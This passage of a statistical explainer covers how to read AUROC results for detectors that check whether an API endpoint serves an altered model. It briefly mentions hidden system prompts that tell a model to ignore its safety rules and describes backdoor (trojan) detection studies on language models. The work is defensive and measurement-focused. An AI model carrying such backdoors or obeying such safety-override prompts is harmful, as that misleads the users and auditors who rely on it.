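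Logprob tracking's 0.915 and B3IT's 0.9 are not comparable, partly because they come from tests on different models and alterations. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models, only four of which were among the five used for logprob tracking. They also extended the benchmark to much weaker alterations, some of which may be almost impossible to detect. For example, pruning one-millionth of a model with half a billion weights removes about 500 weights, and if those are the ones closest to zero, the model barely changes. Very weak noise also barely changes the model if BF16 rounding removes most of it.

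B3IT's comparison also used 50 reference outputs per prompt instead of 10. The harder variants lower the averages and the larger reference raises them, so the net effect is unclear. A fair comparison requires running both detectors in the same experiment. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues did this and report that B3IT approached the performance of logprob tracking without access to logprobs.

Even the ranking of detectors can change from one experiment to another. In the first experiment, the multiple-choice test had a much higher overall area than MET, 0.878 against 0.670, but in the second it did worse than MET on the fine-tuned variants. Several differences could explain the reversal: the first result covers all kinds of alteration and the second only fine-tuning, the experiments used different models, and the second shortened MET's completions from 50 tokens to 5.

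Reporting a separate area for each model, kind of alteration and strength avoids these problems. If a report has room for only one number, sensitivity at 0.9 for a named kind of alteration is easier to interpret than an overall average, because adding weaker variants cannot lower that sensitivity.

### Using the area to choose a score

Zhu and colleagues used the AUROC earlier, to decide what their detector should measure. Their rank-based uniformity test is for open-weight models, where the auditor can run a trusted copy. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint once and to the trusted copy 100 times, scores every answer, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the trusted ones. If the endpoint's answer scores above 70 of the 100 and ties with 10, its percentile is a random number between 0.70 and 0.80. When both models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should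 spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether they do.

The method needs a way to turn an answer into a number. Zhu and colleagues considered five:

- the log-likelihood of the answer under the trusted copy
- the average rank of its tokens, where rank 1 is the token that the trusted copy considers most likely
- the average logarithm of those ranks, called the log-rank
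- the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the trusted copy is about each token
- the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank

An answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 3, for instance, has a log-rank of (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 = 0.37.

To choose among the five, they ran 500 trials for each altered model. In each trial, they took 10 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew 50 answers per prompt from the original model and 50 from the altered one. They computed an AUROC for each prompt and averaged the ten. They tested alterations including quantization and hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, and also compared the original with commercial endpoints. They adopted log-rank because it gave the AUROCs furthest from 0.5 across these comparisons.

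In these trials a case is a single answer, while in TinyChange it is a comparison between two groups of outputs. An area close to 0.5 is therefore less discouraging in these trials. If single answers have normally distributed scores with an area of 0.55, averaging the scores of 100 independent answers raises the area to about 0.90.

Averaging over prompts can also hide an effect here. If an alteration raises the scores on some prompts and lowers them on others, areas of 0.6 and 0.4 average to 0.5. That penalty is sensible for this test because the test pools the percentiles from all prompts, so small shifts in opposite directions largely cancel in its result too. A test that examined each prompt separately might do better with a different score.

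### Power AUC

Zhu and colleagues report their main results with a different measure, called "power AUC". They imagine a provider that sends a share q of requests to the altered model and the rest to the original. For each q from 0 to 1, they measure the test's power, which is the share of 500 trials in which it raises an alarm at a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent. Power AUC is the area under the curve of power against q, rather than under the ROC curve.

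The share q of requests that a provider diverts is another scale of subtlety, since diverting a tenth of them changes the overall output distribution much less than diverting them all. Each value of q has its own ROC curve, and the power curve uses one point from each, at a false positive rate of about 0.05. A power AUC therefore summarizes many mixtures at a single threshold, unlike an AUROC, which covers every threshold for one alteration.

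The two measures have different baselines. A test that raises alarms at random 5 per cent of the time has a power AUC of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.5. A very good detector can have a power AUC of 0.43. A test would get that score if it did no better than those random alarms until 60 per cent of requests went to the altered model, and then raised an alarm every time.

With that in mind, the results for quantized models are easier to read:

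| Altered model | Rank-based test | Text comparison (MMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The text comparison is a version of Gao and colleagues' method that compares characters instead of tokens. Neither test detected much in the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, where the values were close to the 0.05 that a random alarm would score. Hidden system prompts were far easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 on them.

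Power AUC also depends on how closely each test's actual false positive rate matches its nominal rate. Zhu and colleagues included a third method, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same log-rank scores. Its power AUC was 0.001 for 8-bit Gemma and 0.017 for 4-bit Gemma, both below the 0.05 expected from a test that raises alarms at random 5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the test raises false alarms much less often than the permitted 5 per cent, so its threshold is too strict. Loosening the threshold would raise the test's power AUC but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the scores would stay the same.

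## How the choice of unaltered cases changes the result

The AUROC is calculated from pairs of one altered and one unaltered case, so it depends on the unaltered group as much as on the altered one. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the altered scores averaged 0.025 and the unaltered scores 0.015, both with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the area was 0.96. If the unaltered scores instead come from running the original model on several kinds of chip, and average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.006, the area falls to 0.76, even though the detector and the alteration are the same.

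### The same model on the same machine

TinyChange uses a narrow unaltered group, in which only the other requests in the batch vary. This fits Chauvin and colleagues' definition of an alteration, which includes a lasting change of hardware.

Mixed hardware can make a real endpoint's logprobs noisier. Suppose a provider sends half of its requests to each of two kinds of chip, and one kind returns a logprob that is 0.05 higher. Two groups of 10 outputs will rarely contain the same mix of chips, so their average logprobs will typically differ by about 0.01 even if the model hasn't changed. An experimenter could reproduce this noise by drawing both groups from a mixture of chips, but would have to guess the provider's mixture.

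### The same model on different hardware and software

A customer who only wants the promised model may not care which chips it runs on. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) therefore include several ways an honest provider might run the model in the unaltered group. To use their detectors, a verifier feeds the provider's generated text through a trusted copy of the weights and measures how far the results diverge from the provider's.

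One of the two detectors, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. To draw a token, vLLM generates a random number gᵢ for every candidate token i, adds it to the logit zᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

totalᵢ = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes this procedure equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. A verifier with the same seed can predict almost every token. The score is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the token that the provider returned, so it is 0 if the provider returned the token with the highest total. If the verifier's totals are 2.31 for "The" and 2.29 for "A", and the provider returned "A", the score is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A returned token with a total of 0.80 would score 1.51.

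Some tokens get an infinite score because the verifier's sampling filters exclude them as too unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues cap all scores at a high percentile of the honest scores so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

The other detector, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. The provider and the verifier each compress thousands of activation values into a short list of numbers by multiplying them by the same random matrix. The score is the straight-line distance between the two lists. It is informative even when the tokens match, but the provider has to send extra data, and the score cannot be used to check whether the provider drew its tokens correctly.

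Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They ran nine main configurations of each model on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 output tokens per prompt. The reference used vLLM on one H200 chip. Four honest alternatives used four H200s together, one A100, four A100s together, or the HuggingFace library instead of vLLM. Each of the four faulty configurations changed one setting of the reference:

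- 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones
- an 8-bit cache for the intermediate results of earlier tokens (the KV cache)
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- the wrong random seed

A single token is weak evidence because even a faulty configuration often returns the token the verifier expects. Karvonen and colleagues therefore drew batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens at random from one configuration and averaged the scores in each batch, which then counted as one case for the ROC curve. They used half of the tokens to set the cap and fit a simple classifier, and the other half for testing. A batch mixes tokens from many answers, so an area measured on batches of 300 tokens may not apply to a single answer of 300 tokens, where one early error could affect many later scores.

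When the honest group contained only setups that matched the verifier's, Token-DiFR detected all four faults in all three models within a few thousand tokens. Pooling the honest setups made almost no difference for the two smaller models, but it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its AUROCs for Token-DiFR, apparently with the four vLLM setups as the honest group, were:

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
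|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Activation-DiFR needed far fewer tokens to detect quantization. Its area for 4-bit weights was 0.991 with one token and 0.9997 with two. For the 8-bit cache it was 0.921 with one token and 1.000 with 16.

### Why the temperature change disappeared

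The Token-DiFR scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how honest variation can exceed the effect of a fault. The averages and percentiles below leave out the infinite scores, which the last column counts:

| Configuration | Average score | 99th percentile | Tokens ruled out by the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11% |
| Honest, four A100s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12% |
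| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Honest, HuggingFace | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| 8-bit cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.14% |
| Wrong seed | 0.27 | 4.27 | 0.01% |

Apart from the tokens that the filters rule out, the run at the wrong temperature looks more faithful than the honest run on one A100. Larger batches cannot fix this, because they make each configuration's average more precise without changing the order of the averages. If large batches from the temperature run scored above those from three honest setups and below those from the fourth, the area would approach 0.75, which is close to the measured value of 0.769.

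The failure also depends on the score. Cross-entropy, the average negative logprob of the provider's tokens under the trusted copy, was 0.27 in all five honest configurations and 0.29 at the wrong temperature. Changing the hardware barely changed cross-entropy, so it separated the temperature change from the pooled honest group, which Token-DiFR could not do. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such detectors side by side.

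The honest HuggingFace run has a higher average score than the run with 4-bit weights. When Karvonen and colleagues added it to the honest group, the 8-bit cache also became hard to detect. The 4-bit weights remained detectable, probably because the filters rule out almost five times as many of their tokens. Karvonen and colleagues left HuggingFace out of their default honest group because it diverged about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and they considered that too much to tolerate. That is defensible, but it raises the area by removing the honest cases that are hardest to tell from faulty ones. They let the user decide which differences are acceptable.

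Auditors must also decide which commercial services count as unaltered. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B and found that two used an older chat template, the fixed text that a service wraps around each message. The older template probably accounted for much of those two services' divergence from the reference. Whether such a service counts as unaltered depends on whether the auditor cares about the weights alone or the whole service.

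Mixed hardware can also produce a high area when there is nothing to detect. A wrong seed changes which tokens the software draws, but not the activations that a given text produces. Yet for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR's area for the wrong seed was 0.85 with one token and 0.87 with 16.

The likely cause is that the wrong-seed run used one H200, as the reference did, while the other three vLLM setups did not. If its scores are indistinguishable from the reference's and completely separate from those of the other three, the area is ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.875. The classifier was therefore probably detecting the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar but smaller effect for cross-entropy. Running the altered models on the same mix of hardware as the unaltered ones can prevent it.

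### Related models as the comparison group

Research on provenance, meaning a model's origin, often reports AUROCs that look similar but measure something different. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, test whether an outsider can tell that an endpoint serves a descendant of a known model. Their score is a difference in the likelihood of texts and needs only one logprob per token. Across 182 variants in six families, its AUROCs were between 0.85 and 1.00. The comparison group was models from the same family that were not descendants.

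These areas do not measure how well the score detects changes, because the two tasks divide the same models differently:

| What the endpoint serves | Change detection | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| The exact original | Unaltered | Match |
| A fine-tuned copy of the original | Altered | Descendant |
| A separately trained relative | Altered | Not a descendant |

Suppose a score is the same for the original model and every fine-tuned copy, and lower for every other model. Its area under the ROC curve is 1 for provenance but 0.5 for detecting fine-tuning.

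*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a fingerprint whose similarity score can be evidence both that a model is a copy and that it has been changed. The fingerprint records the 20 tokens that a late layer of a model ranks highest after each of 250 prompts. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over the prompts. Quantized copies had a similarity to their originals of 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits. The highest similarity between any two different models was 0.81, so a provenance test can recognise all of these copies. But an original compared with itself on the same machine should score close to 1, so 0.92 would also be strong evidence of a change.

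Provenance areas depend heavily on how closely the models in the comparison group resemble the original. Wu and colleagues' average similarities were:

| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned copy and its original | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

Fine-tuned copies are therefore much easier to tell apart from unrelated models than from the same developer's next generation. When the comparison is with models trained on the same data, the area could even fall below 0.5, though the averages for those models and for fine-tuned copies each come from only three pairs. Wu and colleagues used the similarity to separate same-lineage pairs from other pairs. The area was 0.859 for all 32 models and ranged from 0.820 to 0.903 when they left out one lineage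 at a time.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* uses unrelated models as its baseline, which is usually an easier comparison than Kim and Lee's. It reports a precision of 90 to 95 per cent and a recall of 80 to 90 per cent on benchmarks with more than 600 models. Precision is the share of flagged models that are derived, and recall is the share of derived models that the test flags. Neither can be converted into an AUROC without the underlying scores.

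An unclear definition of the groups can also make an area misleading. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tests a score that compares the token counts two endpoints report for the same texts. In the development data, every pair from the same family scored at least 0.79 and every other pair at most 0.53, which gives an area of 1. In new data, two pairs from the same family scored 0.54 and 0.43. The score measures whether two endpoints split and wrap text in the same way, and members of the same family sometimes differ in this.

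Detecting a change also doesn't identify the new model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of model access, reports evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a specific alternative model. Otherwise, it reports only that the behaviour differs. Kim and Lee recommend their score for screening rather than as proof, because it cannot identify which descendant an endpoint serves and fails against adversarial system prompts.

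### Pooling models with different scales

An experimenter who tests several models has to decide whether to compare each altered case only with unaltered cases of the same model, or with those of all the models. Suppose there is one score of each kind for two models:

| | Unaltered score | Altered score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

Model A scores 0.01 unaltered and 0.02 altered, and model B scores 0.10 unaltered and 0.20 altered. Within each model, the altered score is higher, so each area is 1. Pooling the two models gives four pairs of altered and unaltered scores. The altered score is higher in three of them, but A's altered score is lower than B's unaltered score, so the pooled area is 0.75.

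When an experimenter pools several models, pairs from different models soon outnumber pairs from the same model. With TinyChange's five models, only a fifth of the pairs would compare a variant with its own original, and the rest would partly reflect which models have noisy logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate area for each variant.

Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose a detector cannot detect any alteration but always scores model B higher than model A. If 90 per cent of the unaltered cases come from A and 90 per cent of the altered cases come from B, then 81 per cent of pairs compare an altered B with an unaltered A, and the altered case always scores higher. In another 18 per cent of pairs, both cases come from the same model, and the altered case scores higher in half of them. The pooled area is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

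Medical statisticians know this problem from tests whose results vary with a patient's age or sex. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that a pooled curve can lie above or below each group's curve, even when the test is equally accurate in every group. The pooled curve lies below the covariate-adjusted curve if healthy and diseased patients have the same mix of groups and each group's curve is concave, meaning that it never becomes steeper from left to right.

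A pooled area is still the right figure for an auditor who must apply one threshold to the raw scores of every endpoint, for instance because no earlier measurements exist. In the example, no single threshold detects both alterations without also flagging the unaltered model B. An auditor who can set a separate threshold for each model needs the area for each model.

### Putting scores on a common scale

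Computing a separate area for each model avoids any assumption about how scores compare across models, but it requires enough scores from unaltered cases of each model. It also assumes that the auditor will have such scores for every model when setting thresholds in practice.

Another remedy is to standardise each score using the mean m and standard deviation s of the same model's unaltered scores:

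standardised score = (score − m) / s

Suppose that the scores in the example are now averages of normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for model A and 0.02 for model B. Both altered averages are then five standard deviations above their unaltered averages. The pooled area depends on how much of the difference in scale the experimenter removes:

| Scores | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
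| Raw | 0.75 |
| After subtracting each model's unaltered mean | 0.92 |
| After also dividing by its standard deviation | 1.00 |

Subtracting the mean is not enough, because B's ordinary noise of 0.02 still exceeds A's shift of 0.01. Standardising each model's scores preserves their order, so it doesn't change the area within either model.

Standardised scores are comparable across models only if the models' unaltered scores have distributions of the same shape. If the unaltered scores are normally distributed, 0.13 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. If each score is the absolute difference in one token's logprob, with normal noise, about 0.9 per cent do. The same standardised score is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the second case. The estimated standard deviation also has to be accurate. With 10 normally distributed unaltered scores, the estimate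 is typically off by about a quarter, and with 1,000 by about 2 per cent.

Percentiles remove the assumption about shape. The experimenter replaces each score with the share of the same model's unaltered scores that lie below it, counting ties as half. If 990 of 1,000 unaltered scores are lower and none are equal, the new score is 0.99. A model's AUROC equals the average percentile of its altered cases. The average over all altered cases is therefore the average of the models' AUROCs, weighted by the number of altered cases from each model.

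This is the area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve that Janes and Pepe introduced in 2009. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes software for such curves, defines the adjusted curve as a weighted average of the curves for individual groups. In practice, this means giving each model its own threshold so that all models have the same false positive rate. Percentiles need many unaltered scores, because with only 20, the false positive rate can change only in steps of 5 per cent.

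An adjusted curve can still hide differences between models. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends separate curves when accuracy differs between groups, and the adjusted curve when only the score levels differ. For detectors, that means publishing the area for each model unless the areas are similar. *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) gives a statistical test of whether the adjusted and pooled curves differ. If they do not, and accuracy is the same in every group, pooling the raw scores is acceptable.

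When monitoring commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues standardised each endpoint's scores against its own history. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change when the score was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running mean. The score also had to exceed 1.0, because on a very quiet endpoint a trivial shift can amount to many standard deviations. This method assumes that the history contains no alterations. If a provider switches back and forth between two models, the switches inflate the standard deviation and make later ones harder to flag.

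All these adjustments require the auditor to know which group a case belongs to. The auditor can learn from an endpoint's name which model the provider claims to serve, but usually not which chips it runs on. The high areas under the curve that Karvonen and colleagues found in matched setups therefore apply only to a verifier who knows the provider's hardware and software. The researchers suggest that other verifiers choose one reference setup and introduce a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit cache, to set how much divergence is acceptable.

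## How certain a reported area is

A reported AUROC is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and a different set of cases would give a slightly different value. For one TinyChange variant with an area of 0.9, the typical error is 0.007 by the usual formula. But the published 95 per cent interval for logprob tracking's overall area is much wider, from 0.864 to 0.958, because it includes variation between variants and between models, while the formula covers only variation in the scores.

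### The standard error of a single area

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For an area A, Hanley and McNeil give it as:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random altered cases both score above one random unaltered case. Q₂ is the probability that one random altered case scores above two random unaltered ones. An experimenter can count both from the data or, if the scores roughly follow negative exponential distributions, calculate them from the area:

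Q₁ = A/(2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distributions hardly affects the result, and that for areas above 0.8 this shortcut errs slightly on the cautious side. At an area of 0.9, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, which gives:

| Cases in each group | Standard error | 95% interval (area ± 1.96 SE) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
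| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.886 to 0.914 |

The Q₁ and Q₂ terms account for pairs that share a case. One unusually high unaltered score puts many pairs in the wrong order at once. If the million pairs from 1,000 altered and 1,000 unaltered cases were independent, the standard error would be only 0.0003.

A small group of cases limits how precisely the area can be estimated, however large the other group is. With 20 altered cases, even an unlimited number of unaltered cases lowers the standard error only from 0.051 to 0.046.

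### Two detectors on the same cases

When two detectors score the same cases, their errors tend to go in the same direction. A sample with many subtle alterations lowers both areas, and much of that bad luck cancels in the difference between them:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

Suppose two detectors have areas of 0.90 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.03. If they scored separate cases, the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.042 and could easily be due to chance. If they scored the same cases and the errors in their areas have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.019, and the difference is more than twice its standard error.

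Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for estimating this correlation, on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed that assumption. Their method gives each altered case the share of unaltered cases that score below it, and each unaltered case the share of altered cases that score above it, with ties counting as half. The variance of the area is then:

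Var(A) = (variance of the altered cases' shares)/n₁ + (variance of the unaltered cases' shares)/n₀

In the earlier example with ten scores and an area of 0.86, the altered cases' shares are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, and the unaltered cases' are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. These give a standard error of 0.12. With two detectors, each case has one share from each detector, and the covariance between these shares gives the covariance of the two areas.

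DeLong's method does not fit TinyChange directly. Logprob tracking and the multiple-choice test use different prompts, so their individual scores cannot be paired. The two methods do share the same variants and original models.

### Scores within variants, variants within models

The standard error of 0.007 applies to one variant of one model. It shows how much the area might change if the experimenter drew new scores from that variant and the original model, but not how much it might change with a different fine-tuning run of the same number of steps or a different original model.

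Averaging over many variants doesn't remove all the error from the scores either, because a model's variants share the same unaltered scores. If those happen to be slightly high, all 58 areas will be too low.

The scores also come from a fixed pool of outputs, from which a program can draw any number of scores. With 100,000 scores of each kind, the formula would give a standard error of 0.0007, even though nobody had collected new outputs. This matters little in the logprob tracking experiments, because each pool could supply 500 of the 1,000 unaltered comparisons without repeats.

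The pools were smaller in the later experiments on B3IT, the border-input detector. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues stored 5,000 outputs per prompt and again drew 1,000 scores of each kind. When they reran logprob tracking in these experiments, each score used 50 reference outputs and 10 new ones, so 5,000 outputs were enough for only 83 unaltered comparisons without reusing any output. If the scores carry no more information than those separate comparisons would, the standard error at an area of 0.9 is about 0.02 instead of 0.007. Resampling the stored outputs and recomputing the scores would account for this larger error, but resampling only the scores would not, because it treats them as independent.

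### A bootstrap that follows the nesting

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. For nested data, the program draws at each level in turn:

```
results = empty list
repeat 10,000 times:
    model_averages = empty list
    draw as many models as there are, with replacement
    for each drawn model:
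        U = its unaltered scores, redrawn with replacement
        areas = empty list
        draw as many of its variants as there are, with replacement
        for each drawn variant:
            S = its altered scores, redrawn with replacement
            add AUROC(S, U) to areas
        add the mean of areas to model_averages
    add the mean of model_averages to results
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of results
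```

For each drawn model, the program redraws the unaltered scores once and uses them for all of that model's variants, so an unlucky set affects every variant, as it does in the real experiment.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported an area of 0.915, with an interval of 0.864 to 0.958 that they calculated by resampling models, variants and scores 10,000 times. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.024. If every variant had an area near 0.9, resampling the scores alone would give a standard error of only about 0.001, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of variants and models.

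Even this interval is probably too narrow, because there are only five models. Resampling five models can produce only 126 combinations, however many draws the program makes, and any given model is missing from about a third of the draws. For a plain average of five values, a bootstrap interval is typically less than two-thirds as wide as the textbook interval, which corrects for small samples. The models were also not a random sample. None has more than 8 billion weights, so the interval is weak evidence about a commercial model many times that size.

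### What the published intervals cover

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used a different method for the error bars on their curves of area against strength of alteration. They held the models and variants fixed and resampled only the scores, 250 times. With so few repeats, each end of a 95 per cent interval depends on about six extreme results, so the ends are rather uncertain.

| Published interval | What it resamples | Question it answers |
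|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking, overall area | Models, variants and scores | What would the average be with similar models and another mix of these alterations? |
| Logprob tracking, area at each strength | Models and scores | What would the average be at this strength with similar models? |
| B3IT, area at each strength | Scores only | What would these same models and variants give with newly drawn scores? |

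A reader who wants to know whether a detector will work on a new model needs an interval that accounts for variation between models. B3IT's area of 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning is an average over nine models. If only the scores were resampled, the interval would be roughly ±0.005 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. If the areas for the nine models had a standard deviation of 0.1, the uncertainty from the choice of models would be about ±0.07, more than ten times as large.

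Resampling variants also has a drawback, because it widens the interval for reasons unrelated to how well the detector works at a given strength. The experimenters chose the strengths in TinyChange on purpose, so the variants are not a random sample, and a draw that happens to contain mostly gross alterations gives a high average. This is a good reason to leave variants out of the resampling when plotting one strength at a time.

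### Whether overlapping intervals settle a comparison

The multiple-choice test has an area of 0.878, with an interval of 0.802 to 0.944 that mostly overlaps the interval for logprob tracking. Both detectors ran on the same variants, so each interval includes variation that they share, and the overlap does not show that neither detector is better.

The interval widths imply standard errors of 0.024 and 0.036. The standard error of the difference of 0.037 depends on how strongly the two averages rise and fall together:

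| Correlation between the two averages | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.022 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 2.1 |

The difference reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if the correlation is about 0.88 or higher. The correlation is surely positive, since both detectors catch large alterations more easily than subtle ones, but the paper doesn't report its value. The two intervals are therefore not enough to determine which detector has the higher overall area.

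A small change to the bootstrap would test whether two detectors differ. Each repeat would use the same drawn models and variants for both detectors and record the difference between their averages. If the middle 95 per cent of these differences excludes 0, the detectors differ. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a similar idea to compare their 16 prompts. They measured each prompt's area relative to the average of all prompts on the same model. This removed the differences between models and let them look for a gap of only about 0.01 between the shortest and longest prompts.

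Model Equality Testing's interval, 0.612 to 0.731, lies entirely below logprob tracking's. The gap between the two areas is about six standard errors, even if the two estimates are uncorrelated.

### When each model gives only one score

Some detectors look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. They usually give each model a single score, such as the probability that it contains a backdoor. The number of cases is then the number of models, so the experimenter needs another model for each additional score.

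*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a scanner called DistScan on models that locate objects in images. In its first experiments, the area was 1.00 in most settings. In 18 further settings, with 360 models in total, the mean area was 0.87. The paper gives no interval for this mean, but Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a rough one. If each setting had 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, an area of 0.87 in one setting would have a standard error of 0.08. The mean over 18 settings would have a standard error of 0.02, which gives an interval of about 0.83 to 0.91. This interval treats the 18 settings as fixed, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

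The evidence that DistScan beats its rivals is stronger than these intervals suggest, again because the comparisons are paired. DistScan had the highest area in all 18 new settings. If it were only as good as one of its rivals, its chance of beating that rival in all 18 would be about 1 in 260,000.

*EntropyScan* (2026) used a larger set of 96 backdoored and 96 clean models that process both images and text. An area of 0.9 measured on that set would still have a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.045. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80 per cent chance of telling an area of 0.90 from one of 0.95 requires 228 cases of each kind for each detector, if the two detectors use separate cases.

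Tests on language models can be much smaller. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) measures its detector's AUROC on six clean and six backdoored copies of Llama 2 7B. The models come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

A perfect result on a test set of this size is weak evidence, but the usual methods report no uncertainty. At an area of 1, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1, so Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0. DeLong's method also gives 0, and every bootstrap sample has an area of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that symmetric intervals fail near 1 and recommend exact, asymmetric ones.

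One way to get a lower limit is to ask how often an imperfect detector would separate the two groups completely by luck. The negative exponential model behind the shortcut for Q₁ and Q₂ gives these answers:

| Models in each group | Chance of observing 1.00 if the true area is 0.9 | True area at which 1.00 occurs 2.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.94 |
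| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.99 |

With six models in each group, an observed area of 1.00 is compatible with a true area as low as 0.72. Other score distributions would shift this limit somewhat.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours for scoring on hidden test models. A detector that assigns scores at random has a 1 in 924 chance of perfectly separating six altered models from six unaltered ones. Over 100 independent attempts, which would take 50 days at that rate, the chance of at least one perfect result is about 10 per cent. The organisers held back another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

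Models in such a test can also resemble each other more than the models a user will encounter do. All of TrojAI's large language models were fine-tuned from existing models, because training them from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues note that detection is much easier when all the models descend from one source, since a detector can examine how each model differs from that source.

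## From an area to a working alarm

An auditor has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and even a precisely measured AUROC doesn't determine how many alterations that threshold will catch. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, one detector with an AUROC of 0.90 may catch 30 per cent of alterations, while another with the same AUROC may catch 80 per cent.

### Equal areas, unequal detection

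Suppose that a "smooth" detector's altered and unaltered scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads. Its area is 0.90 when the separation is 1.81. An "all-or-nothing" detector gives 80 per cent of altered cases a score above every unaltered one and scores the other 20 per cent exactly as if they were unaltered. Its area is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.90. Their true positive rates are:

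| False positive rate | Smooth detector | All-or-nothing detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 10% | 70% | 82% |
| 21% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 97% | 90% |

The smooth detector's ROC curve rises steeply from the bottom left corner and bends gradually towards the top right. The all-or-nothing detector's curve runs straight up the left edge to a true positive rate of 0.80 and then follows a straight line to the top right corner. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 21 per cent. To the right of that point the smooth detector makes up all the area it lost on the left, but few auditors would accept so many false alarms.

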